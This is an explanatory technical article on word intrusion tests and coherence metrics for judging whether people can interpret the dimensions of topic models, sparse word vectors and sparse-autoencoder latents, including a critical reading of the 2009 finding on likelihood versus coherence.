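# Word intrusion tests and coherence metrics: from topic models and sparse word vectors to transformer latents

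## What do topics, sparse word dimensions and transformer latents have in common?

Word intrusion tests and coherence metrics measure whether people can make sense of the dimensions that a statistical model finds in text. Researchers developed them from 2009 on for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into overlapping themes, and later applied them to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words in language software. Researchers now need the same kind of measurement for sparse autoencoders, networks that break the internal state of a language model into thousands of small parts. In each case an algorithm works through unlabelled text and returns dimensions with index numbers instead of names, so people look at the items with the highest values on a dimension and guess what it stands for.

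An intrusion test checks whether a dimension's top items belong together by hiding one wrong item among them and asking a judge to find it. A coherence metric is meant to predict such judgments without people, usually from how often words occur together. Each dimension is part of a table of numbers, but what the rows and columns represent differs between topic models, sparse word vectors and transformers.

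### Documents and topics

A topic model is a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of topics, where each topic is a probability distribution over words. The standard example is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) proposed in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* as a random procedure for generating documents. LDA first draws the document's topic proportions, which add up to one, from a Dirichlet distribution. For each word position, it then picks a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic. The model does not take word order into account. Fitting LDA means finding the topics and proportions that make the observed words probable.

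The result is a table of documents by topics and a second table of topics by words. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, show three topics from a model of *New York Times* articles, with top words that begin "computer, technology, system", "sell, sale, store" and "play, film, movie". Cut down to these three topics and filled with invented numbers, the tables could look like this:

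| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on film downloads | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Article on a shopping website | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Theatre review | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

| | computer | store | movie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Topic 2 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| Topic 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.030 |

Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any word in any document. For "movie" in the article on film downloads it is 0.45 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.030, or about 1.3%. A good fit means high probabilities for words that really occur, in documents that played no part in training. This is the held-out likelihood. Blei and colleagues kept back 10% of their documents to compute it and reported it as perplexity:

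$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_d \log p(\mathbf{w}_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right)$$

Here $p(\mathbf{w}_d)$ is the probability of test document $d$, and $N_d$ is the number of words in it. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2,000 is equivalent to choosing uniformly at random among 2,000 words at every position.

To find out what a topic is about, people ignore all this, sort one row of the second table and read the top words. Blei and colleagues did this for a 100-topic model of 16,000 newswire articles. They printed the top fifteen words of four topics and named the topics "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education".

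### Words and dimensions

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents one word, learned from the words it occurs with, so that words with similar neighbours get similar lists. GloVe and word2vec are two widely used methods for producing such vectors, often with 300 numbers per word. Stacked up, the vectors form a table with a row for each word and a column for each dimension, and the words with extreme values in a column usually have no clear theme in common. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) took a few random words, found the GloVe dimensions on which each had its largest values, and listed the other words with extreme values on those dimensions. One dimension with the list "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational" came up for both "mathematics" and "remote". Training on word co-occurrence determines how the vectors lie relative to one another. Rotating all the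 vectors together preserves those relations but changes the numbers in every column, so there is little reason to expect an individual column to have a clear meaning.

The SPINE method turns such vectors into sparse ones, in which most entries are at or near zero. It converts a table of 15,000 words by 300 dimensions into one of 15,000 by 1,000, with every entry between 0 and 1. The column headings below are top words from SPINE dimensions built on word2vec; the values are again invented.

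| | theorem, mathematical, equations | mountainous, hilly, impoverished | button, click, keyboard | browser, app, downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| remote | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| internet | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two senses of "remote", "far away" and "a device with buttons", have separate columns. Fit now depends on how accurately the sparse vector can rebuild the original 300 numbers, rather than on how well the model predicts documents. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the rebuilt and original vectors, averaged over the vocabulary.

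### Tokens and latents

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new vector for every token at each layer. These vectors are its activations. In some parts of the network each coordinate belongs to a neuron, so neurons are the obvious units to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A unit that is active in several contexts with unrelated meanings is called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that runs across many neurons.

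A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ from a few active units out of a large set, and each of these units is a latent:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The number $f_i$ is the activation strength of latent $i$ on this token. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the strength is never negative. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activation strengths, $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Some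 later designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

The third table therefore has a row for every token in its context. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script and another for DNA sequences, and a few rows with invented strengths might be:

| | Arabic script | DNA sequence |
|---|---|---|
| last piece of an Arabic letter | 6.1 | 0 |
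| "CAT" inside a long string of A, C, G and T | 0 | 4.3 |
| "CAT" in "CAT scan" | 0 | 0 |

A latent can take different values on the same token in different contexts, so a list of top words is not enough. People instead read the passages on which the latent is most active, with the active tokens highlighted. These passages show the latent at its most specific. In Bricken and colleagues' measurements, text in Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent had a strength above 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active.

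The third table is also by far the largest. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual text generation, uses dictionaries of 10,000 to 100,000 latents with hundreds active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) derive the SAE objective from a topic model and note that traditional topic models have far fewer dimensions.

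### Why few and positive values should help

When psychologists ask people to describe things, people list a few characteristic properties of each, and the lists have limited overlap. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, a description of Pittsburgh might include erratic weather and large bridges, but it would be inefficient to add that the city lacks the Statue of Liberty. Sparse vectors are similar to these lists because they have few nonzero values, and requiring those values to be non-negative prevents them from representing absent properties with negative numbers.

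Non-negativity and sparsity also make a dimension easier to explain from its top items. A dimension with positive and negative values has two ends, which may hold unrelated groups of words, while a non-negative one has only one. If a dimension is zero on nearly every item, its top items make up a fair part of its nonzero values, whereas the top ten words of a dense dimension leave out thousands of others with sizeable values.

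Non-negativity is strictest in topic models, where every number in both tables is a probability and contributions can only add up. SPINE and sparse autoencoders also have non-negative coefficients, but these multiply directions that contain both positive and negative numbers, so two active latents can still partly cancel each other.

Even very sparse units can be unreadable, because an unreadable solution can have a lower training loss. Bricken and colleagues first tried to build transformers whose own neurons were sparse, with as few as one active at a time, and still got polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a toy case in which a single neuron is either on or off and four equally common inputs, A to D, are each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the network predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln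 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. This advantage of the polysemantic neuron can disappear under squared error, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained on, so the argument applies more to sparse language models than to SAEs.

### No answer key

Topics, sparse word dimensions and transformer latents have no list of correct answers, so we can't count their mistakes as we would for an ordinary classifier. Chang and colleagues pointed out that there isn't a gold-standard list of topics for every corpus, and the same problem applies to latents. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that only synthetic experiments offer a known dictionary to check against, because the experimenters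 generated the data from it. In a real language model, each proposed meaning needs its own validation.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found none that satisfied them. They first tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data. This did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. For example, runs with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than much sparser ones. They instead used a combination of checks, including inspecting the latents themselves.

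Comparing two training runs is a poor substitute for checking labels against known answers. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the same SAE trained twice on the same model and data may yield different concepts. Some dimensions do recur. The Arabic latent had a counterpart in a dictionary for a second transformer trained from a different random start, and the two latents had a correlation of 0.91. But the Arabic latent was unusually clean, and a dimension can recur even if its label is wrong.

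Training doesn't aim at readability either. The SAE objective has terms for reconstruction and sparsity, and held-out likelihood depends only on the probabilities a model assigns to words. In a 2003 footnote, Blei and colleagues explained that they called their latent variables "topics" to exploit intuitions about text, but made no epistemological claims for them beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions.

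Authors have often filled the gap by printing examples. Chang and colleagues complained that most topic modelling papers either displayed some topics or asserted that topics were meaningful. Showing four named topics out of 100 leaves 96 unseen, and even those four are less coherent than their names suggest. The "Education" list includes "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which come from Haitian politics. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had cherry-picked the latents in their detailed case studies, and they examined the typical latent separately.

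More informatively, Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five latents in the arbitrary order of their dictionary. For each latent, a language model wrote a description from sample passages, then used it to predict activation strengths on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, worse than no description. The highest-scoring description, at 0.57, was of activation on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns. All five descriptions sound plausible, which is why Lamsiyah and colleagues grade a label that rests on selected examples as weak evidence.

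### Coherence, fit and usefulness

The examples were supposed to establish coherence, the degree to which people see the top items of a dimension as one recognisable category. This judgment varies with what readers know. Someone who followed Haitian politics in the 1980s would recognise "Manigat, Namphy, Haiti" as a clear group, but most others would not. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their corpora because early trials had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge.

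Researchers disagree slightly about what a person must be able to do with a latent for it to count as interpretable. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, calls a dimension interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and defines a concept as something that a description in ordinary language can identify. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object to requiring a description. They consider it enough that a person grasps the latent intuitively and can tell active from inactive examples, even without a phrase for it. Their standard is closer to the older work on topics, where judges only had to identify the word that did not belong.

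On either definition, coherence is separate from usefulness and from fit, which is calculated without a reader. Blei and colleagues replaced the word counts of news documents with the proportions of 50 topics, which cut the number of inputs to a classifier by 99.6%. The classifier's accuracy rose in almost all cases and fell only slightly in the rest, and this did not require anyone to read the topics. Conversely, a readable dimension can help one task and hurt another. Among the studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues compare, one removes information about a text's language to improve search across languages, while another strengthens the same information to make a model answer in a chosen language.

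## How does a word intrusion test work?

Chang and colleagues designed the word intrusion test for topic models. A judge sees a topic's five top words mixed with one added word and tries to pick out this intruder. If most judges find it, the five topic words probably have something in common that people can see.

### Building a test item

The researchers make each item in four steps:

1. They pick a topic at random from the fitted model and take its five most probable words.
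2. They collect words that have a low probability in this topic but a high probability in some other topic, and draw one of them at random as the intruder.
3. They shuffle the six words.
4. They show the list to a judge, who chooses the word that does not belong with the others.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the test with two lists. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people readily choose "apple", because all the other words are animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", removing any one word leaves five unrelated words. One judge might choose "Zaire" as the only place name and another "platypus" as the only animal, but neither has a good reason, so the choices should be close to random.

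The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Eight of them judged each item, and a job of ten items paid between $0.07 and $0.15. Chang and colleagues told them to go by the meanings of the words and ignore grammar and spelling. After answering, the judges could look up the planted word, which was presented as another user's choice. The researchers encouraged them to follow their own opinions anyway, and found in small trials that this information did not bias the answers.

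### What the intruder rules prevent

The intruder must have a low probability in the topic being tested, because otherwise it might belong there. If the planted word in the animal list were "sheep", even a judge who understood the topic perfectly could not identify it.

The intruder also needs a high probability in some other topic, because judges can reject a very rare word without noticing what the other words have in common. Morstatter and Liu (2016), in *A Novel Measure for Coherence in Statistical Topic Models*, describe their intruders only as low-probability words, and their printed examples include "bubblegrunge", "anagarika" and "resynthesized". The topics with these intruders all had perfect scores, but those scores are weak evidence of coherence because a word like "bubblegrunge" would stand out in almost any list.

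Chang and colleagues do not give exact cut-offs for "low" and "high". Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content*, took their intruders from the top twenty words of another topic. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, used a word from the lower half of the tested topic's ranking that was also in the top 10% of at least one other topic. They also matched the intruder to the topic's top words in corpus frequency, so that judges could not use frequency as a clue. The 2009 rules allow that clue, because a specialised topic can give a high probability to a word that is rare in the corpus as a whole. Prouteau and colleagues also included control items with an obvious intruder to check that judges were paying attention.

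These rules don't limit how closely the intruder's own topic may be related to the tested one, so judges may miss the intruder even when the five topic words fit together well. For example, "barn" could have a low probability in a topic about animals and a high one in a topic about farming, but it would be hard to reject next to "horse", "pig" and "cow". Chang and colleagues suspected this problem in the correlated topic model, a relative of LDA that represents which topics tend to occur together. The model did worse with their judges than its held-out likelihood suggested.

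### Scoring a topic, and two ways to fail

The score of a topic is its intrusion accuracy, the share of judges who find the intruder. Chang and colleagues call it model precision and define it as

$$\text{MP}_k^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}\left(i_{k,s}^m = \omega_k^m\right)$$

Here $\omega_k^m$ is the intruder inserted among the words of topic $k$ from model $m$, $i_{k,s}^m$ is the word that judge $s$ chose, and $S$ is the number of judges. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two words are the same and 0 otherwise. With eight judges, the score can take nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125.

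A low score can have two causes. Judges may scatter their choices over the list, as they probably would for "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", or they may agree on the wrong word. In a 50-topic LDA model of *New York Times* articles, one topic had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight judges chose "taxis", although it was one of the topic's own words. At most one judge chose the planted word, so the accuracy was 0.125 or 0.

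The judges evidently saw a political theme with one stray word, "taxis", that the model had put into it. If eight people guessed blindly, the chance that at least seven of them would choose the same wrong word is only about 1 in 8,000. By accuracy alone, though, this topic is no better than a random list, because blind guessing finds the intruder one time in six, or about 17%. Someone browsing the topics could ignore "taxis" and still make good use of this one, which isn't possible with a list of unrelated words. It is therefore worth keeping the number of votes for every word as well as the number of hits.

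A stray word can also go unnoticed if judges find the intruder anyway. Morstatter and Liu had a topic with the top words "canada, canadian, north, ontario, http" and the intruder "shipping". It scored a perfect 1.0, although "http" has nothing to do with Canada. To detect such cases they asked judges to choose two words instead of one. The first choice should be the intruder. If the topic is coherent, judges have no obvious second candidate and their votes should spread over the five topic words, whereas a stray word will attract most of them. Morstatter and Liu measure the spread by its entropy:

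$$H(p_1, \ldots, p_5) = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that a judge chooses topic word $i$. Entropy is highest when the votes are evenly spread. It was 0.202 for the Canadian topic and 1.000 for "film, series, show, television, films", which also had perfect accuracy. Across 185 LDA topics from Wikipedia, the entropy had almost no correlation with ordinary intrusion accuracy (0.09).

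Entropy can't replace accuracy, though. In a list of unrelated words, the second choices scatter too, so an incoherent topic can have high entropy. Only the combination of high accuracy and high entropy suggests that all five words belong together.

### Topic intrusion

Word intrusion tests the table of topics by words. A model can do well on this test and still assign its topics to the wrong documents, so Chang and colleagues devised a second test for the table of documents by topics. The judge sees the title and first few sentences of a document, together with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics to which the model gives the highest proportions in the document, and the researchers draw the fourth at random from the topics with low proportions. The judge has to pick the topic that does not belong.

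Some wrong answers are worse than others here, since a judge may reject a topic that supposedly makes up half of the document or one that makes up a twentieth. Chang and colleagues therefore score each document $d$ by its topic log odds:

$$\text{TLO}_d^m = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\log \hat\theta_{d,j_{d,*}}^m - \log \hat\theta_{d,j_{d,s}}^m\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta_{d,j}^m$ is the model's estimate of the proportion of topic $j$ in the document, $j_{d,*}$ is the planted topic, and $j_{d,s}$ is the topic that judge $s$ chose. A correct answer contributes zero, which is also the highest possible score.

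Suppose the three assigned topics have proportions of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, and the planted one has 0.001. A judge who rejects the smallest assigned topic contributes log(0.001/0.10), or −4.6, while one who rejects the largest contributes −6.2. If one judge makes each of these mistakes and the other six of eight are right, the document's score is −10.8/8, or about −1.35. In the 2009 experiment, the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop" scored high because it is about one specific subject. The article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored low because the judges' choices differed from the model's.

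Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, found a flaw in the topic log odds formula. They clustered word vectors into 100 topics to build a deliberately uninformative model. Its topics made sense, such as "river, creek, lake, rivers, dam", but it gave all of them nearly equal proportions in every document. On Associated Press articles, judges found the planted topic only 39% of the time, against 84% for LDA, with chance at 25%. Yet the clustering model had the better topic log odds, −0.12 against −0.78. If every proportion is close to 0.01, choosing a topic with 0.0105 when the planted one has 0.0095 still scores log(0.0095/0.0105), or −0.10. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect score by giving all topics nearly equal proportions.

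Bhatia and colleagues recommend the share of correct choices instead, as in word intrusion. They also required the planted topic to have a high proportion in at least one other document, because judges could reject a junk topic that fits no document without reading the article. Their results show why the document test is needed as well as the word test. Judges would probably have found it easy to spot an intruder word in the river topic, but that test could not have revealed that the model was poor at telling which articles were about rivers.

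### Rating topics directly

*Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence* (Newman, Lau and colleagues, 2010) introduced a simpler method, in which people read a topic's top words and rate how coherent they are. The usual scale has three points, according to *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021). Because this method has no intruder, the result does not depend on which word the researchers planted.

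This makes ratings better at catching some of the failures above. A rater can mark down the Canadian topic for "http", or give the political topic a middling score for "taxis" even though its intrusion accuracy is near zero. A coherent topic also doesn't get a lower rating when its intruder came from a closely related topic.

The weakness of ratings is that no answer can be wrong. Raters know that the words come from one topic, and they can imagine a connection between almost any five words. Someone might decide that "car, teacher, agile, blue" is about school transport and give it a 2. In an intrusion test, the judge has to use the theme to find the word that doesn't belong, and an invented theme will often lead to the wrong choice. Raters also need to agree on what each score means. For this reason, Airoldi and Bischof, who used both tasks in one experiment, gave their raters examples of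 coherent and incoherent topics. They then asked which of three topic summaries was the most coherent and allowed "no preference" so that people would not choose arbitrarily.

Word intrusion and direct ratings often lead to similar conclusions. Bhatia and colleagues report that Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found a strong correlation between the two. Disagreements are still useful for diagnosis, because a topic with a good rating but a poor intrusion score may have had an intruder that was hard to spot.

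Both methods use one topic's words at a time and can miss that a model has split one theme into several near-identical topics. Prouteau and colleagues designed a separate task, topic word mixing, to detect this. The judge sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the lists contain the top eight words of a single topic, and the others combine the top four words from each of two very similar topics. Four words are always in bold, and in a mixed list these four come from the same topic, so judges don't have to sort the words into groups themselves.

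Models can rank very differently on the two kinds of test. Of the six methods that Prouteau and colleagues compared, Top2Vec, which finds topics by clustering document vectors, had the lowest accuracy on word intrusion (69%) and the highest score on topic word mixing. Its topics were distinct from one another, but the top words within each topic fit together less well than those from the other methods. Judges agreed much less on the mixing task, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.27, compared with 0.69 for word intrusion. The researchers had chosen the pairs of topics that were easiest to confuse.

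### How much of the score is luck?

With six words and eight judges, blind guessing produces 1.3 hits per topic on average, but some topics will get more. The probability of exactly $h$ hits is

$$P(h) = \binom{8}{h}\left(\frac{1}{6}\right)^h\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{8-h}$$

Adding up these probabilities gives the following chances for a topic that nobody understands:

| Hits out of 8 | Probability by guessing | Expected number of such topics out of 50 |
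|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 39.5% | 19.8 |
| 3 or more | 13.5% | 6.7 |
| 4 or more | 3.1% | 1.5 |
| 5 or more | 0.5% | 0.2 |

If all the topics of a 50-topic model were unreadable, one or two would still reach an accuracy of 0.5 or higher by chance. The average over the whole model is much more reliable because it is based on 400 judgments. If the judges guessed blindly, that average would fall within about four percentage points of 17% in 95% of experiments.

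These figures apply when people guess independently and choose each word equally often. Real judges share habits, and several may pick "Zaire" for the same superficial reason. If "Zaire" is the intruder, an incoherent topic gets a high score more often than the table shows.

The chance level also depends on the number of items. Chang and colleagues showed six words, while Prouteau and colleagues showed five, which raises it from 17% to 20%. To compare such tests, suppose that a judge either knows the answer, with probability $k$, or guesses blindly and is right with probability $c$. The expected accuracy is then $a = k + (1-k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives the corrected score:

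$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. A negative value means that judges did worse than chance, as with "taxis", where the corrected score was −0.05 or −0.20. The correction makes the most difference at low accuracies:

| Items shown | Chance level | Corrected score for 40% accuracy | For 70% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
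| 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 17% | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.88 |

The formula does not correct for the difficulty of the intruder, because $c$ depends only on how many items the judge sees. Suppose that 95% of judges find "apple" among the five animals but only 60% find "barn". The corrected scores are 0.94 and 0.52, even though the topic is the same. The assumption that judges either know or guess is also too simple. Someone who is sure that three of the words belong together will guess among the other three and be right one time in three, and the formula counts part of that luck as knowledge.

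Prouteau and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the intruder got closer in meaning to the topic words. If one model's intruders are closer than another's, a difference in scores may come from the intruders instead of the topics, even after correction for chance. They recommend controlling this similarity when choosing the intruders.

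## Did topic models with better likelihood have less coherent topics?

Chang and colleagues used their two intrusion tests to compare three topic models. The model that usually predicted unseen documents best had the topics that judges found hardest to make sense of. They wrote in their abstract that models with better held-out likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics", but later authors often restate this as a negative correlation between fit and coherence. The experiment is much better evidence for the weaker claim that a higher likelihood is no reason to expect more coherent topics.

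### The 2009 experiment

Chang and colleagues used 8,447 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with about one million words, and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with about three million. They removed very common words and any term that occurred in fewer than five documents, which left vocabularies of 8,269 words for the *Times* and 15,273 for Wikipedia. They trained on 80% of the documents and kept the rest for testing.

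The three models differ in what they assume about a document's topic proportions. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) assumes nothing and fits separate proportions to every training document, so its number of parameters grows with the collection. LDA uses a Dirichlet distribution, under which topics are nearly independent of one another. The correlated topic model (CTM) uses a logistic normal distribution, which can represent correlations between topics, such as an article about medicine being more likely than most to also be about biology.

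Chang and colleagues fitted each model to each corpus with 50, 100 and 150 topics, which makes 18 fitted models. Eight paid workers judged every item. The table gives the average log probability per word on the test documents, where values closer to zero are better and bold marks the best in each row:

| Corpus | Topics | pLSI | LDA | CTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 50 | −7.3384 | **−7.3214** | −7.3335 |
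| *New York Times* | 100 | −7.2834 | −7.2761 | **−7.2647** |
| *New York Times* | 150 | **−7.2382** | −7.2477 | −7.2467 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | −7.5378 | **−7.5257** | −7.5332 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.4748 | −7.4629 | **−7.4385** |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.4355 | −7.4266 | **−7.3872** |

These differences look tiny because they are on a log scale. For CTM on Wikipedia, going from 50 to 150 topics lowers perplexity by 14%, from about 1,869 (exp(7.5332)) to about 1,615 (exp(7.3872)). Differences between models with the same number of topics are much smaller. The largest is about 5%, between CTM and pLSI on Wikipedia with 150 topics. On the *Times* with 150 topics, CTM's perplexity is only 0.1% lower than LDA's.

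CTM leads in only three of the six rows. It looks stronger on a second measure. Chang and colleagues ranked the whole vocabulary by predicted probability and averaged the ranks of the words that occurred in a test document. CTM had the best average rank in five rows. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, its average rank was 852, compared with 930 for LDA.

Judges identified intruding words most accurately in LDA's topics in most cases and least accurately in CTM's, while accuracy for pLSI fell as the number of topics grew. The plotted accuracies run from roughly 65% to 80%, far above the chance level of 17%. Chang and colleagues drew a regression line of accuracy on likelihood for each model, and the lines sloped downward, meaning that accuracy tended to fall as likelihood rose. They suggested that topics become more fine-grained and less useful to people as their number grows.

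Results on the document test were more mixed. CTM again did worst, and its topic log odds fell as its likelihood rose. For LDA and pLSI, topic log odds stayed nearly constant across 50, 100 and 150 topics, although likelihood improved at each step. Topic log odds can also differ between models even when judges are right equally often. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the British National Corpus was 66% for both LDA and CTM, but their topic log odds were −1.84 and −1.60.

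### Why a good fit does not guarantee coherence

*Sparse Stochastic Inference for Latent Dirichlet allocation* (2012) points out that likelihood scores documents, whereas coherence scores individual topics. A word's probability in a document is a sum over all the topics, and quite different sets of topics can give the same sum.

Suppose that every article in a collection is between 40% and 60% about sport and otherwise about politics. A model could have one topic for each subject, or two topics that both mix them. With invented probabilities for four words, the choices are:

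| | ball | team | vote | law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Mixture A | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Mixture B | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.018 |

In an article that is 55% sport, the first model gives "ball" a probability of 0.55 × 0.050, or 0.0275. The second model describes the same article as 75% mixture A and 25% mixture B, which gives 0.75 × 0.030 + 0.25 × 0.020, also 0.0275. The two models agree on every other word too, so they assign the same likelihood to any test document from this collection. But a judge who reads "ball, vote, team, law" in one of the second model's topics has little chance of finding an intruder.

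An article entirely about sport would break the tie, because no combination of the mixtures can reproduce it. Likelihood therefore favours cleaner topics when the documents are varied enough. The example gives no reason to expect a better fit to make topics less coherent, so a claim that it does would need separate evidence.

### How strong is the evidence for a trade-off?

Chang and colleagues say that traditional metrics are negatively correlated with their measures, but they report no correlation coefficient, confidence interval or significance test for the relationship between likelihood and the judgments. They do report that intrusion accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.235 with the number of dictionary senses of the displayed words and 0.109 with a measure of those words' similarity in meaning. Later work has compared models more strictly. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*,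 for instance, uses a proportion test for each pair of models.

Each regression line runs through only three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. Its slope depends mostly on the two end points, so a downward slope shows little more than that judges did worse with 150 topics than with 50. At an accuracy of around 75%, with 400 judgments for the smaller model and 1,200 for the larger, chance variation in the judgments could shift this difference by up to about five percentage points in either direction. Refitting a model from another random start might shift it further, and each setting was fitted only once.

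A bigger problem is that the number of topics changes along each line. Likelihood improves with more topics for every model on both corpora, so the lines don't separate the effect of a better fit from the effect of more topics. More topics can also make the intrusion test harder. If a model has a single topic for animals, "pig" has a high probability in it and can't be its intruder. If the model splits this topic into pets and farm animals, "pig" can have a low probability in the pet topic and a high one in the farm topic, so it can be the intruder for "dog, cat, hamster". Accuracy could then fall even if both new topics make sense.

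Comparing models with the same number of topics is fairer. At 50 topics, LDA had the best likelihood on both corpora, and it usually did best with the judges too, so the two measures may not conflict there. On the *Times* with 150 topics, LDA and CTM predicted almost equally well, so fit can't explain the judges' preference between them. The clearest conflict is on Wikipedia with 100 and 150 topics, where CTM predicted best but still did worst with the judges. Its perplexity was about 2% and 4% lower than LDA's, respectively.

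Such small margins also depend on how one calculates likelihood. Chang and colleagues estimated a test document's topic proportions from the same words whose probability they then calculated, which may favour models that adapt easily to a single document. *Sparse Stochastic Inference* instead goes through each test document from left to right and calculates a probability at every position. The 2009 study also used the single most probable proportions for pLSI but an average over plausible ones for LDA and CTM. According to *A Survey on Neural Topic Models* (2024), differences in approximation like these make likelihoods inconsistent between topic models, which is one reason researchers now use perplexity less often.

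### Was CTM unlucky with its intruders?

CTM's low scores might still be due to closely related intruders, as Chang and colleagues suspected, instead of incoherent topics. Lau and colleagues had workers rate the topics of the same 18 models directly, without intruders, and obtained an average of 8.4 ratings per topic. Across the nine models for each corpus, the correlation between a model's average rating and its average intrusion accuracy was 0.900 on Wikipedia and 0.915 on the *Times*. If related intruders alone had put CTM last, its ratings should have been much better than its accuracy, and the correlations would probably have been lower. The correlations don't rule out that related intruders exaggerated the gap between CTM and the other models.

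For single topics, the choice of intruder clearly affected accuracy. Workers gave a Wikipedia topic with "composer, jazz, music, opera, piano" the highest possible rating, but its intrusion accuracy was only 0.63 because the intruder was "singer". Another topic, with "census, ethnic, female, male, population" and the intruder "village", had a rating of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 but an accuracy of 0.25. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was about 0.65 over individual topics, much weaker than over whole models.

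The fitting algorithm may also be partly responsible for CTM's poor result in 2009. *Probable convexity and its application to Correlated Topic Models* (2013) compares the usual way of fitting CTM with a new one called fCTM. The two reached similar likelihoods, but the usual method had lower coherence, and its coherence seemed to fall faster as the number of topics increased. These coherence values come from a formula rather than from judges. If they are right, the choice of algorithm can change coherence while leaving likelihood about the same.

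Bhatia and colleagues used 100 topics for every model. On Associated Press articles, judges found the planted topic less often for CTM than for LDA (64% against 84%), which fits the 2009 ranking, but the two models were level on the British National Corpus. Bhatia and colleagues did not report perplexity, so we can't tell from their results whether the model with better likelihood did worse.

### Later comparisons

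The closest follow-up is *Evaluating topic model interpretability from a primary care physician perspective*, which describes LDA models with 50, 100 and 150 topics, fitted to clinical reports and judged by physicians and graduate students. The 150-topic model had the best likelihood, but judges found intruder words most accurately with 100 topics. Choosing the number of topics by likelihood would therefore have missed the most readable model. Likelihood and readability did not always move in opposite directions, though, since accuracy rose between 50 and 100 topics before falling at 150. The three models represented the documents' content about equally well.

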